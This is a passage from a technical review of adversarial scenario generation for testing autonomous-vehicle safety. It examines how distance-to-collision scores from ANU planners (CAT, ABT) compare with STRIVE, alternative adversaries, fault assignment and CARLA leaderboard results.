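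Ang and Kurniawati give no value for H and do not say what CAT does when no limit reaches H. A test centre would need to settle both before comparing vehicles, particularly because H, like the 2021 cap, affects how the score responds to noise in a vehicle's behaviour. The chosen limit can also change during a run. For example, an adversary may start with a limit of 2 metres from the safe path and switch to 4 metres when the car brakes earlier than expected.

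### The test on recorded traffic

Before using CAT to score driving software, Ang and Kurniawati tested how well it finds collisions. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of traffic recorded in Boston and Singapore, and compared CAT with both ABT alone and STRIVE, a machine-learning method.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presents STRIVE, which uses a neural network trained on recordings of how groups of vehicles move. The network represents each vehicle's future motion as a short list of numbers. Starting from a real scene, STRIVE adjusts these numbers over 200 rounds to make some vehicle collide with the tested one, while penalising motion to which the network assigns a low probability. The adjustment also favours numbers near their starting values. This differs from keeping the path close in metres,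 so STRIVE was not built to minimise the Fréchet distance.

Ang and Kurniawati used 327 of the 368 scenes from STRIVE's evaluation, leaving out 41 in which the adversary was already colliding with its surroundings. In each scene, every method controlled the vehicle that STRIVE had selected. STRIVE could use a continuous range of actions, while the other methods were limited to 25. Ang and Kurniawati ran CAT and ABT ten times on each scene because both involve random sampling, and ran STRIVE once.

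Like the 2021 planner, ABT used a distance penalty. At each step, the penalty was w points for every metre between the adversary and the safe path. The researchers tried three values of w.

| Method | Planning time | Scenes with a collision, out of 327 | Collision rate in those scenes | Mean Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, all collisions | 373 s per scene | 162 | – | – |
| STRIVE, valid collisions | 373 s per scene | 142 | – | 9.94 |
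| ABT, w = 1 | 3 s per step | 192 | 86.9% | 8.02 |
| ABT, w = 5 | 3 s per step | 179 | 90.7% | 6.93 |
| ABT, w = 10 | 3 s per step | 146 | 79.5% | 4.23 |
| CAT | 3 s per step | 205 | 88.1% | 7.23 |
| CAT | 6 s per step | 211 | 88.3% | 7.34 |
| CAT | 9 s per step | 211 | 90.0% | 7.25 |

The valid count for STRIVE excludes 20 scenes in which the adversary broke traffic rules, such as by driving off the road or across a divider. In their online summary of the project, Ang and Kurniawati suggest that inaccuracies in the learned traffic model are the likely cause. In CAT and ABT, the planning problem includes a penalty for hitting the surroundings.

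CAT clearly found more collisions than STRIVE. Its ten attempts helped but do not explain the lead. A collision rate of 88% in 205 scenes suggests that one attempt per scene would have found about 181 collisions, compared with STRIVE's 142. The same calculation gives about 116 for ABT with w = 10.

CAT was also faster than STRIVE, although STRIVE ran on a newer graphics card. CAT planned for 3 seconds per step and a scene took eight steps on average, so one attempt took about 24 seconds. Ten attempts would take about four minutes, still less than one attempt with STRIVE. Ang and Kurniawati used a traffic model that STRIVE's developers had already trained, and they estimate that retraining it on their own machine would have taken about 150 hours.

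The comparison with ABT is less clear, and the table does not support the broader claim that CAT finds the closest collisions. Ang and Kurniawati write that CAT's trajectories have the lowest distance, at 7.23, compared with 9.94 for STRIVE and 8.02 for ABT, but the ABT figure is for w = 1. With higher penalties, ABT averaged 6.93 and 4.23, both lower than CAT, although it found collisions in fewer scenes. CAT did better than ABT with w = 1 on both measures, and did not require anyone to choose a penalty.

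### When the planner finds no collision

These averages are hard to compare because each method's mean distance includes only the scenes where that method found a collision. A planner that finds collisions only in easy scenes, where a small deviation is enough, will have a low average. If it improves and finds collisions in some difficult scenes too, its average may rise.

This could explain much of the gap between CAT and ABT with w = 10. Suppose ABT's 146 scenes were all among CAT's 205. If selection explained the whole gap, CAT would also average 4.23 in those 146 scenes, and its other 59 would need to average 14.7 to produce its overall mean of 7.23. The standard deviation across CAT's scenes would then be at least 4.73, but the paper reports a spread of 4.59, which is probably a standard deviation. On these assumptions, selection could account for most of the difference but not all,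 so ABT must also have found some closer collisions in the same scenes, as expected from its heavier penalty on distance.

When Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method, they avoided this problem by using only the 139 scenes in which both methods had caused a collision. The same restriction would make the comparison between CAT and ABT much more informative.

It would work less well for comparing vehicles, because a missing collision may be evidence of safety. For example, a company might test two releases of its software on five safe paths. The closest collisions are 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4 metres away with the old release and 1, 6, 6, 6 and 6 metres away with the new one, so the new release is at least as good on every path. But the planner cannot find collisions more than 5 metres from the safe path, so it finds only one for the new release, at 1 metre.

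| Treatment of missing collisions | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| True average, if the planner could find them all | 3.4 m | 5.0 m |
| Leave them out | 3.4 m | 1.0 m |
| Use only paths with a collision for both releases | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Count each as 5 m | 3.4 m | 4.2 m |
| Count each as 50 m | 3.4 m | 40.2 m |

Leaving out the missing cases makes the safer release look much worse, because the improvement means its average no longer includes the largest distances. Comparing only shared paths hides the improvement completely.

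Computer scientists meet the same problem when they time programs and stop the slow ones at a cut-off. According to *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021), ignoring the unfinished runs or recording them as if they had finished at the cut-off systematically underestimates the true running time. The automatic tuning method in *ParamILS* (2014) counts each unfinished run as a multiple of the cut-off.

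Counting a missing collision as 5 metres puts the two releases in the right order, though it still understates the new one. A multiple of ten makes the score little more than a count of the paths on which the planner failed. Using the median would avoid choosing a multiple as long as the planner succeeded on more than half the paths, but it could hide a minority of dangerous paths. In this example, the new release's median is above 5 metres, which does not reveal that one path has a collision only 1 metre away.

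*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), a paper on fooling image classifiers, states that its average image distortion covers only successful attacks, and it also reports a curve. A similar curve for vehicles could show the share of safe paths on which the planner found a collision within 1 metre, within 2 metres and so on. Paths on which it found no collision would keep the curve below 100%, and they would not need a made-up distance.

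The published vehicle scores include every safe path, but choices made before the calculation can have a similar effect to leaving some out. Cai Huang and Kurniawati used safe paths from real pedestrians and adjusted the car's dynamics so that collisions could still happen. Before running STRIVE, Rempe and colleagues removed scenes where a collision would be difficult or impossible. Removing such scenes makes sense for producing difficult training examples, but in a safety rating it would exclude situations that a vehicle handles well.

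The score also leaves out the number of attempts needed to produce the collisions, which is useful evidence about safety. If a tester repeats the simulation until there are 50 collisions for each safe path, a car that the adversary hits on nine out of ten attempts can receive the same score as a car it hits on one out of ten.

It would also be wrong to treat every missing collision as a sign of safety, because the planner may have failed to find one. With 3 seconds of planning per step, CAT found no collision in 122 of the 327 nuScenes scenes. With 6 seconds, the number fell to 116, so a collision was possible in at least six of those 122 scenes. If a test centre gave full credit for such cases, a vehicle could raise its score by being difficult to predict, even if it were no harder to hit.

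## What changes when other adversaries are used

In both ANU papers, the adversary looks for the collision closest to a safe path. A tester could instead use a pedestrian who follows a script, makes the worst possible move, finds the most likely way for the car to fail, or behaves like people in recorded traffic. Each adversary tests something different, so a car can do well against one and badly against another.

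### One crossing, five results

This illustrative example does not come from any of the papers. The car is again Cai Huang and Kurniawati's most cautious simple car, which cannot steer. It starts braking from 8⅓ metres per second at a distance of 11.4 metres and stops 1.5 metres short. The pedestrian's safe path runs straight across the road, starting 1.5 metres to the side of the car's line of travel, and the pedestrian can move at up to 2.5 metres per second.

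Random errors in the car's estimate of its distance from the pedestrian replace the random braking in the 2021 experiments. Ordinary pedestrians also drift randomly along the road. The errors and the drift both follow normal distributions with mean zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the errors and 0.3 metres for the drift.

| Adversary | What the tester looks for | Result for this car |
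|---|---|---|
| Closest collision | The smallest change of path that causes a collision | 1.5 m on average |
| Scripted | A collision on one fixed crossing | About 1 run in 740 |
| Worst case | A move that the car could not escape even with perfect braking | Exists once the car is within 15.7 m |
| Most likely failure | The least unusual events that cause a collision | A 0.4 m sidestep and a 1.1 m sensor error |
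| Learned behaviour | Collisions with typical pedestrians | About 1 crossing in 200 |

The closest-collision adversary has to walk the 1.5 metres the car leaves free. This gap is smaller when the car brakes late and larger when it brakes early, but the differences cancel out in the average.

### A scripted pedestrian

With a scripted adversary, such as Euro NCAP's dummy, every car faces the same crossing. The tester does not have to search for anything, and the test is easy to repeat and explain. In the example, the car hits the scripted pedestrian only if it overestimates the distance by at least 1.5 metres, or three standard deviations.

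A pass gives little information about similar crossings. With accurate sensors, a car that stopped 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian would also pass, although the pedestrian could reach it by leaning slightly.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati suggest using regulators' scripted crossings as safe trajectories and searching near them for collisions, which they think regulators would accept more readily. The familiar scripted test would then also measure safety margin, but only for cars that pass it.

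### A worst-case adversary

*A Novel Method to Evaluate the Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Every, Barickman and colleagues, describes a way to check, at any moment of a drive, whether another driver has a move that the tested vehicle cannot escape. The method lists the accelerations available to the tested vehicle and to another vehicle nearby, then works out where each choice leads. The results form a grid, with a row for each choice by the other driver and a column for each choice by the tested vehicle. The method marks a cell if the two vehicles would touch. If every cell in a row is marked, the tested vehicle cannot escape that move.

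Some of the same researchers later developed the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM). It is based on the other vehicle making the worst possible move and the tested vehicle making the best possible response.

In the example, the car needs 2.4 seconds and 9.9 metres to stop from full speed. A pedestrian can cover almost 6 metres in that time, enough to step into the car's path and walk 5.8 metres towards it. A determined pedestrian 15.7 metres away can therefore reach the car before it stops, even if it brakes immediately.

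That distance is the same for all nine simple cars, because none of them has started braking by then. The calculation assumes the best possible braking instead of using each car's own braking rule, so it rates the situation a car is in, not how its software would respond. A car that slowed down well before reaching any pedestrian would do better, but at 15.7 metres, a car whose software ignored pedestrians would get the same result as the most cautious of the nine.

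*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compared MPrISM with two other metrics in simulated traffic. The researchers calculated when each crash had become unavoidable and checked whether each metric had raised an alarm by then. MPrISM had the highest recall, meaning it missed the smallest share of dangerous moments. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, which assumes that other vehicles keep their speed and heading, had the highest overall accuracy.

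This pattern suggests that MPrISM raised more false alarms, as expected of a metric that treats every driver as an attacker. But Yan and colleagues counted any alarm on a trip without a crash as false, even if there was a near miss. A score meant to measure margin for error should react to near misses, so their comparison somewhat understates how well MPrISM suits this purpose.

### The most likely failure

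Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable way for a system to fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controls both the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. At each step, it loses more points the more unusual its chosen values are, and it loses at least 10,000 points if the run ends without a collision. It therefore favours collisions caused by fairly ordinary events.

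They measure how unusual the values are with the Mahalanobis distance, which extends the idea of "so many standard deviations from the average" to several quantities at once. For a sidestep of s metres and a sensor error of e metres, the example gives

M = √[ (s / 0.3)² + (e / 0.5)² ]

A collision requires s + e to be at least 1.5 metres. M is 5 if the pedestrian's sidestep accounts for all of that distance, and 3 if the sensor error does. M is lowest, at about 2.6, when the sidestep is 0.4 metres and the error is 1.1 metres. The closest-collision adversary cannot choose this combination because it does not control the car's sensors.

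The answer is only as reliable as the model of normal behavior. Koren and colleagues assume that a pedestrian, on average, holds course whatever the car does, and leave a more realistic model to future work.

The most likely failure can also be a poor guide to the total risk. Suppose one car has a single way of crashing, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per crossing, and another has a hundred separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in a million. AST would make the first car look worse, although the second would crash about ten times as often.

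### Behaviour learned from traffic

A tester can also train a neural network on recordings of real road users and use it to control the adversary. If the network is accurate and the tester does not interfere with it, the share of crossings that end in a collision estimates the real risk. In the example, drift and sensor error together have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.58 metres. The car's margin of 1.5 metres is about 2.6 times that, so about one crossing in 200 ends in a collision.

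Collisions with a good car would be much rarer than this, so researchers usually push the learned behaviour towards a crash. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with collision-constrained flow matching. Flow matching turns random numbers into a plausible sequence of driving actions in small steps. After each step, CCFM adjusts the sequence so it should lead to a chosen type of collision (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on). The adjustment also sets the point of contact, the angle between the vehicles and the severity.

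CCFM caused collisions in up to 46.4% of scenes from nuScenes and 83.1% from another dataset, nuPlan. Many of the planned collisions never happen, probably because the method imposes its conditions on the tested vehicle's predicted motion, but the vehicle replans twice a second.

These rates measure how well the generator causes crashes, not the risk on the road. CCFM controls only vehicles. A pedestrian version would need recordings of pedestrians, including enough of the unusual behaviour that leads to collisions.

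### What the adversary is allowed to do

Neither ANU paper assigns fault or excludes collisions with a vehicle that has already stopped. In the example, the pedestrian moves 1.5 metres and just reaches the front of a stationary car. If the tester counted only impacts at 2 metres per second or more, the pedestrian would have to meet the car 2² / (2 × 3.5), or about 0.6 metres, before its stopping point. The car's score would then rise from 1.5 to 2.1 metres.

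The ANU pedestrian also moves quickly, at 2.5 metres per second, while Koren and colleagues give 1.5 metres per second as the average walking speed. At that slower speed, the distance at which a worst-case pedestrian can force a collision falls from 15.7 to 13.2 metres.

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, point out that a tester could in theory force any test to fail by making unrealistic changes, such as giving other vehicles excessive speeds. Their method looks for failures by making small changes to near misses. However, one of these changes gives the nearest vehicle a random steering value from the full range the simulator accepts. The simulation stays valid, but the steering need not resemble a driver's.

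#### Fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Collisions that are not the car's fault are a practical problem in this kind of testing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran ordinary AST with a single pedestrian and found that the car was not at fault in most of the resulting collisions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, the search kept finding cases where a car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to it.

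They dealt with this by adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS defines a minimum safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes too short. A road user who does not respond properly is responsible for the collision. For a car approaching a pedestrian who is not moving along the road, the safe distance is

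d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is its response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it must then apply. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, and a = 1 and b = 3.5 metres per second squared, the car in the example has a safe distance of 15.4 metres. It starts braking about 0.48 seconds after coming within that distance, just inside the 0.5-second response time. The least cautious of the nine simple cars takes about 1.3 seconds, so it would be at fault if the pedestrian were also too close from the side.

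When Corso and colleagues included RSS in the reward, every collision they found involved some improper behaviour by the car. In most of them, the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian because of sensor noise, and they consider the car clearly to blame. But the search chose that noise, so this judgement is fair only if real sensors make errors that large.

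Adding RSS to the distance score would also leave the tester with no distances to average for the cautious car when its sensors are accurate. The car always responds properly in that case, so none of its collisions would count.

#### Limits on foreseeable behaviour

A tester can also limit the adversary's behaviour before the search begins. The IEEE 2846-2022 standard covers the assumptions about other road users that are used in safety models. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), these include what those road users may reasonably and foreseeably do. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) follows the standard and derives limits on road users' motion for four scenarios, using recorded data and a measurable rate of occurrence. A regulator could therefore know roughly how often real people exceed a limit.

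The limit can decide the result. Suppose pedestrians in the example may walk towards the car at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and the test ends when the car stops. They cover only 1.2 metres while the car brakes, so no collision is possible if the sensors are accurate. If the limit is 1 metre per second, a pedestrian can reach the car while it is still moving at 1.7 metres per second. A strict limit rules out absurd attacks, but it could also exclude a child running into the road. This is rare on any one crossing, but a safe car should be able to handle it.

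#### Comparison with a careful driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, assign fault by replaying each collision. They keep the adversary's path fixed and replace the tested vehicle's response with one from a model of a careful and competent driver. If the model avoids the collision, they attribute the collision to the tested vehicle.

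The main driver model in the CARS study comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It would have avoided only 7.3% of the collisions produced by STRIVE, the method that Ang and Kurniawati compared with CAT. It would have avoided 44.8% of those produced by another generator, SafeSim, and 88.7% of those produced by CARS, the study's own method. Two other driver models would have avoided 79.7% and 97.1% of the same CARS collisions, so the percentage also depends on the driver model.

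These tests involved only vehicles, and replaying a fixed path could give odd results for pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian walks 1.5 metres and touches the stationary car in the example. The same steps would not have reached a careful driver who had stopped 3 metres back. The car would therefore count as at fault in the replay, even though it was standing still and had braked properly under RSS.

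### Adaptive attacks or a shared set

An adaptive adversary can find weaknesses that a fixed test would miss. Ang and Kurniawati contrast such an adversary with the leaderboard of the CARLA driving simulator, which keeps its test routes secret. Developers can submit at most five times a month and may wait up to four weeks for a result. Users have also obtained different scores after resubmitting the same published software, and the secrecy makes it hard to find out why.

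The objection to adaptive tests is that each car faces different attacks, so a low score may mean that the car is easy to hit or that the planner happened to model it well. Using the same attacks for every car avoids this problem, but the tester still has to choose a target to build them against. The following invented collision rates show how much that choice can matter.

| Attacks | Car A | Car B |
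|---|---|---|
| Built against A | 60% | 20% |
| Built against B | 25% | 50% |
| Both sets, equally weighted | 42.5% | 35% |

If each car faces only the attacks built against it, A does slightly worse than B, at 60% compared with 50%. A looks three times as dangerous as B if both face the attacks built against A, but half as dangerous if both face those built against B. Combining the two sets is fairer, but the result still depends on which cars are included. If a third car resembled A, the attacks built against it would probably work better on A than on B.

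#### Do attacks transfer?

*Challenger* (2025) comes closest to testing systems on a shared set of traffic scenarios. It used four systems that drive directly from camera images. The researchers selected scenarios in which one system failed and ran them on the other three, and a substantial share caused failures in those systems too. However, they counted a scenario as transferring if the second system crashed in even one attempt, and some of these scenarios may have been difficult for any driver.

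*Off the Rails* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a different kind of attack. The researchers designed a pattern of image noise to attack each of four driving systems, then added it unchanged to the camera images of the other three. The patterns had almost no effect on systems from a different design family and a partial effect on systems from the same family. If road users' movements transferred as poorly, a shared set of movements would strongly favour cars unlike the one it was developed against. But a pedestrian in the way is a physical obstacle for every car, so movements probably transfer better than image noise.

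The settings of a shared test can also change how far apart two planners score. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned planners, Flow Planner and Diffusion Planner, on the same 82 cases of a vehicle braking ahead. It counted only at-fault collisions and departures from the drivable area as failures. With the default settings, Flow Planner failed 14% of the time and Diffusion Planner 9%. Changing one constant in the scenario generator raised the rates to 57% and 28%. Flow Planner was worse both times, but the gap grew from 5 percentage points to 29.

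Testers could also share the adversary's policy instead of its exact movements. Xiao and colleagues trained their adversary against one planner and then used it against two others without retraining. The careful driver would still have avoided 87.8% and 86.0% of the resulting collisions, compared with 88.7% for the original planner. The collisions therefore stayed mostly avoidable, but these percentages don't measure how often the adversary caused them. Because the adversary reacts to each car, cars tested against the same policy would still not face the same movements.

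*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could be used to compare two releases of the same software. Lee developed it for aircraft collision avoidance. A tester would need to run the search in both directions, because looking only for failures unique to the new release could make it seem worse than the old one even if it fixed more problems than it introduced.

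Neither ANU paper reports testing one car against the trajectories that hit another. Ang and Kurniawati produced 500 colliding trajectories for each of four driving systems in every scenario, so trying each set on the other three systems would take 6,000 runs per scenario, with no planning. These runs would give collision rates, not distances, because a path that only just hits one car may narrowly miss another. The tester would have to search again to find how far the path would have to change to hit the second car.

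## Tests of the score against collision rates

Both ANU papers test the score in the same way. The researchers score several cars, then run each one again with an adversary that follows a prepared path and does not try to hit the car. A car's collision rate is the share of these runs that end in a collision. If the score measures safety, cars with higher scores should have lower collision rates.

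### Nine braking rules

In the 2021 test, Cai Huang and Kurniawati scored their nine simple cars, which had the same random variation and differed only in C, the multiplier that sets how early the car brakes for a pedestrian. Each score was the average of 500 distances, and each collision rate came from 500 plain runs. They ran the test once with safe paths from real pedestrians and once with computer-generated safe paths.

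The table below shows the effect of C when nothing is random and the pedestrian stands in the lane. It is calculated from the published settings and leaves out the 0.3 seconds between the car's decisions, during which the car covers 2.5 metres at full speed.

| C | Braking starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 m | Reaches the pedestrian at 5.9 m/s, 0.10 s later than without braking |
| 0.625 | 6.2 m | Reaches the pedestrian at 5.1 m/s, 0.18 s later |
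| 0.75 | 7.4 m | Reaches the pedestrian at 4.2 m/s, 0.30 s later |
| 0.875 | 8.7 m | Reaches the pedestrian at 2.9 m/s, 0.50 s later |
| 1.0 | 9.9 m | Stops at the pedestrian |
| 1.05 | 10.4 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 1.1 | 10.9 m | Stops 1.0 m short |
| 1.125 | 11.2 m | Stops 1.2 m short |
| 1.15 | 11.4 m | Stops 1.5 m short |

Braking gives a walking pedestrian more time to get out of the way, even when the car brakes too late to stop. A pedestrian moving at 2.5 metres per second gets 0.25 metres farther across in the extra time when C is 0.5, and 1.2 metres farther when C is 0.875.

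As C increased, the score rose for both sets of safe paths and the collision rate fell. Any useful safety score should pass this test, because braking earlier leaves more room in front of the car, which should both prevent collisions and move the nearest collision farther away. The adversary also knew each car's value of C. The result provides little evidence about how well the score ranks cars that differ in several ways at once, for example when one brakes early but often fails to see pedestrians.

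### Real pedestrians and a golf cart

The real paths come from an experiment that Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) describe in *Top-view Trajectories*. Members of an Ohio State University laboratory walked back and forth across part of a parking lot while a golf cart drove through it and a drone filmed from above. Their only instruction was to walk from one small area to another.

The recorded pedestrians walked at an average of 1.24 metres per second, about half the speed of the simulated adversary. By walking at its usual speed, the adversary could reach the car's path earlier than the person in the recording, and the Fréchet distance does not account for this difference in timing.

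The golf cart was also smaller than the simulated car. Cai Huang and Kurniawati shrank the simulated car to match, then changed its dynamics so that collisions could still happen. The paper does not give the new settings.

Scores were consistently higher with the real paths, and collision rates were lower for all but the most aggressive car, where they were almost equal. Cai Huang and Kurniawati treat this as further support for the score. But the paths, the car's size and its dynamics changed together, and a smaller car is harder to hit anyway. Comparisons within one set of paths are more reliable because only C changes.

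### The most aggressive car

The exception was the car with C = 0.5, whose two scores differed by more than 0.5 even though its collision rates were effectively the same. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of plain runs with the real paths and 80% with the generated ones, and with 500 runs, each rate is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati blame the adversary's model of the car, which left out the variation in braking, so the score did not reflect it. This car is the only one of the nine that, on average, starts braking when it can no longer avoid the collision, so they argue that errors in braking can strongly affect the collision rate. They suggest giving the adversary a model with more uncertainty.

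The published noise settings do not fit this explanation well, because it relies on the braking error, which the model left out, being larger than the speed error. A 10% error in braking of 3.5 metres per second squared changes the car's speed by only about 0.1 metres per second over a 0.3-second step. A 5% error in speed is 0.42 metres per second at full speed, and 0.29 at the 5.9 metres per second at which this car reaches the pedestrian.

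The safe paths may be part of the problem. Cai Huang and Kurniawati did not require a safe path to be safe for the car under test, and this car hit the pedestrian in about four out of five attempts. The closest colliding trajectory was therefore often the "safe" path itself, so the distance should have been close to zero. But if the calculation included the part of the path after the collision, it would have added a distance that could differ between the two sets of paths. Repeating the test with braking noise in the adversary's model would show whether their explanation is right, but the paper reports no such test.

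### A learned controller with no collisions

Cai Huang and Kurniawati also tested a machine-learning controller that came with the CARLA simulator. They used only its cruising and emergency-stop modes, because the others dealt with traffic lights, speed limits and following other cars. The controller scored 2.31 with the generated paths and 5.70 with the real ones, and had no collisions in either case.

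Zero collisions in 500 independent runs is consistent with any collision rate up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A safety score would be most useful in a case like this, where counting collisions gives so little information, but for the same reason the collision rates cannot confirm the scores. The same software scored more than twice as high on one set of paths as on the other, and the researchers did not test a second learned controller for comparison.

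How the paths were generated may explain part of the gap. The planner used a model of this same controller and rewarded the pedestrian for reaching the other side as fast as possible without a collision. A pedestrian in a hurry will tend to pass close to the car, so a small change of path can cause a crash. The people in the parking lot had no reason to pass so close. The changes to the car's size and dynamics may also have contributed. A score of 5.70 therefore does not mean that the controller is safer than one that scored 2.31 on different paths.

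### Four complete driving systems

Ang and Kurniawati ran a harder test in 2024, using four neural-network driving systems. All four had learned by imitating an expert driver in simulation:

- TCP uses only cameras. It predicts both a path and direct steering and pedal commands, and combines them differently depending on whether the car is turning.
- TransFuser++ (TF++), which Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) introduced in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, predicts a path and a target speed. When it is unsure which speed is right, it takes an average weighted by its confidence in each.
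- NEAT compresses camera images into an overhead view of the road.
- AIM converts images into waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed times.

Ang and Kurniawati used two scenarios, each on wet and dry roads. In one, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, and in the other, the car had to merge between two vehicles in the next lane. To measure collision rates, they ran each system 5,000 times in each scenario, with 50 runs on each of 100 random safe paths.

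In all four combinations of scenario and road surface, the systems with higher scores had lower collision rates. This is better evidence than the 2021 result, because the systems differ in many ways and the adversary had to work from an imperfect model of each one. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the collision rates in any one combination. However, the four matches are not independent, because they involve the same systems.

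The lane-merging match is also harder to interpret because it is unclear what the distances measured when the adversary cars could change only their speed.

#### Comparison with the CARLA leaderboard

Ang and Kurniawati also compared their rankings with results from the CARLA leaderboard, where the systems drive longer routes through traffic. The collision rates are per kilometre.

| System | Driving score | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with vehicles |
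|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 75.14 | 0 | 0.32 |
| TF++ | 66.32 | 0 | 0.50 |
| NEAT | 21.83 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| AIM | 19.38 | 0.18 | 1.53 |

The lane-merging scores ranked the systems in the same order as their collisions with vehicles did, with TCP safest and AIM least safe. The pedestrian-crossing scores did not match the leaderboard.

Ang and Kurniawati suggest that traffic on the leaderboard routes slows the cars down, which makes it easier to brake for pedestrians. But slower driving would change the systems' order only if it helped some more than others. They also mention situations they did not test, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle or appearing just after a turn, and say that the mismatch needs further investigation. The leaderboard's pedestrian collision rates cannot separate TCP from TF++, since neither hit a pedestrian.

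The pedestrian-crossing scores did match the collision rates in the same scenario, so the mismatch is not necessarily a fault in the score. The safest system on an empty road may not be the safest in traffic, and a ranking from one scenario could mislead a buyer even if it is accurate for that scenario.

The leaderboard's driving score is a weaker comparison than its collision figures because it also rewards progress. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. OpenCodePapers' *autonomous-driving-on-carla-leaderboard* lists TCP with 85.63% completion and a factor of 0.87, and TF++ with 78.57% and 0.84. If TF++ had completed as much of the route as TCP, it would have scored about 72, so roughly two-thirds of the gap between their driving scores comes from progress rather than infractions.

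On later leaderboard routes, which are longer, a car can improve its driving score by stopping early to avoid further penalties. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports a large effect of this kind, and also reports that scores for identical software could differ by more than one point between submissions.

OpenCodePapers lists the 66.32 under "TF++ WP", which appears to be a version of TF++ that predicts waypoints. Ang and Kurniawati describe the version that predicts a target speed, so the leaderboard figure may be for a different program than the one they tested. The difference probably matters little, because the two kinds of output had almost the same average driving score, 49 and 50, in Jaeger and colleagues' experiments.

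Differences between trained copies of one design may matter more. When Jaeger and colleagues trained an earlier version of TransFuser three times, the driving score averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 9 between copies. Ang and Kurniawati used networks that the developers had already trained, so their ranking applies to those particular networks, and another trained copy of NEAT might rank differently.

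They call the four systems the leaderboard's top four, but OpenCodePapers lists ReasonNet and InterFuser above TCP, and LAV between TF++ and NEAT. Including weaker systems made the test easier in one respect, because TF++ had three times NEAT's driving score. A buyer would more often choose between systems with closer scores.

### NEAT on a wet road

In the 2024 paper's pedestrian crossing scenario, NEAT had a higher safety score and a lower collision rate on a wet road than on a dry one. Ang and Kurniawati had expected cars to be at least as safe in the dry, but they observed that NEAT drove more slowly and braked earlier in the wet.

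This is good evidence that the score responds to how a system drives. A tester who deducted points for wet roads would have misjudged NEAT. However, the paper does not state whether the wet setting reduced the tyres' grip or only changed what the cameras saw. Slower driving would naturally make the car safer if the grip stayed the same, but if the grip was lower, NEAT's caution more than made up for it.

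Jaeger and colleagues' work suggests one possible reason for the caution. Their expert driver chose between target speeds of 0, 7, 18 and 29 kilometres per hour, but a TransFuser network trained to copy it by predicting waypoints produced speeds across the whole range. Under uncertainty about whether to keep going or stop, the network predicted an intermediate speed, so the car slowed down. NEAT also predicts waypoints, so an unfamiliar-looking wet road might have slowed it in the same way. But TCP and AIM use waypoints too, and Ang and Kurniawati report no similar reversal for them, so this can be only part of the explanation.

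### Newer systems and later work

These four systems are now mainly of historical interest. AIM and NEAT date from 2021, TCP from 2022 and TF++ from 2023. *LEAD* (Nguyen, 2026) presents TransFuser v6, a successor to TF++ that scores 95 on Bench2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark. *Bench2Drive* has 220 short routes built around dangerous situations, and its public table lists AlignDrive at 89.07, BridgeDrive at 86.87, HiP-AD at 86.77 and R2SE at 86.28. These scores are not comparable with those on the old leaderboard. Some of the newer systems are less than a point apart, so ranking them would be a much harder test of the distance score than separating TCP from AIM.

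No group outside ANU appears to have published a test of the score. Ivan Ang presented his research at ANU in December 2025 under the title "User-centric Assessment of Robotic Systems via POMDP Planning of Adversaries". A blog post about the talk, Higher Education Whisperer's *Testing the Saftey of Smart Cars* (2025), mentions his criticism of dummy-based braking tests but gives no new results for the score. On his website, Ang says he plans to extend the method to robot arms. In 2025 he announced an internship at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on the safety of robot arms.

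### Testing the score where collisions are rare

The published tests can confirm the score only where collisions are common enough to count, and there a tester could rank the cars by collision rate instead. Ranking by collision rate might take no longer than computing the score. One of Ang and Kurniawati's scores could require about eleven hours of planning, which is enough time for the 5,000 plain runs if each run lasts eight seconds or less.

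The score would be more valuable for cars that almost never crash in plain runs, but the two papers report a collision rate for only one such car, the learned controller from 2021, and one car is not enough to test a ranking. To fill this gap, a researcher could raise C above 1.15 for the simple braking cars until collisions became rare, then measure the rates with a very large number of plain runs. For a car that crashes once in 10,000 crossings, a million runs would produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The cars run in a simple C++ program, so this many runs should be feasible. If the scores still ranked the cars correctly, that would be much stronger evidence than the existing tests provide.

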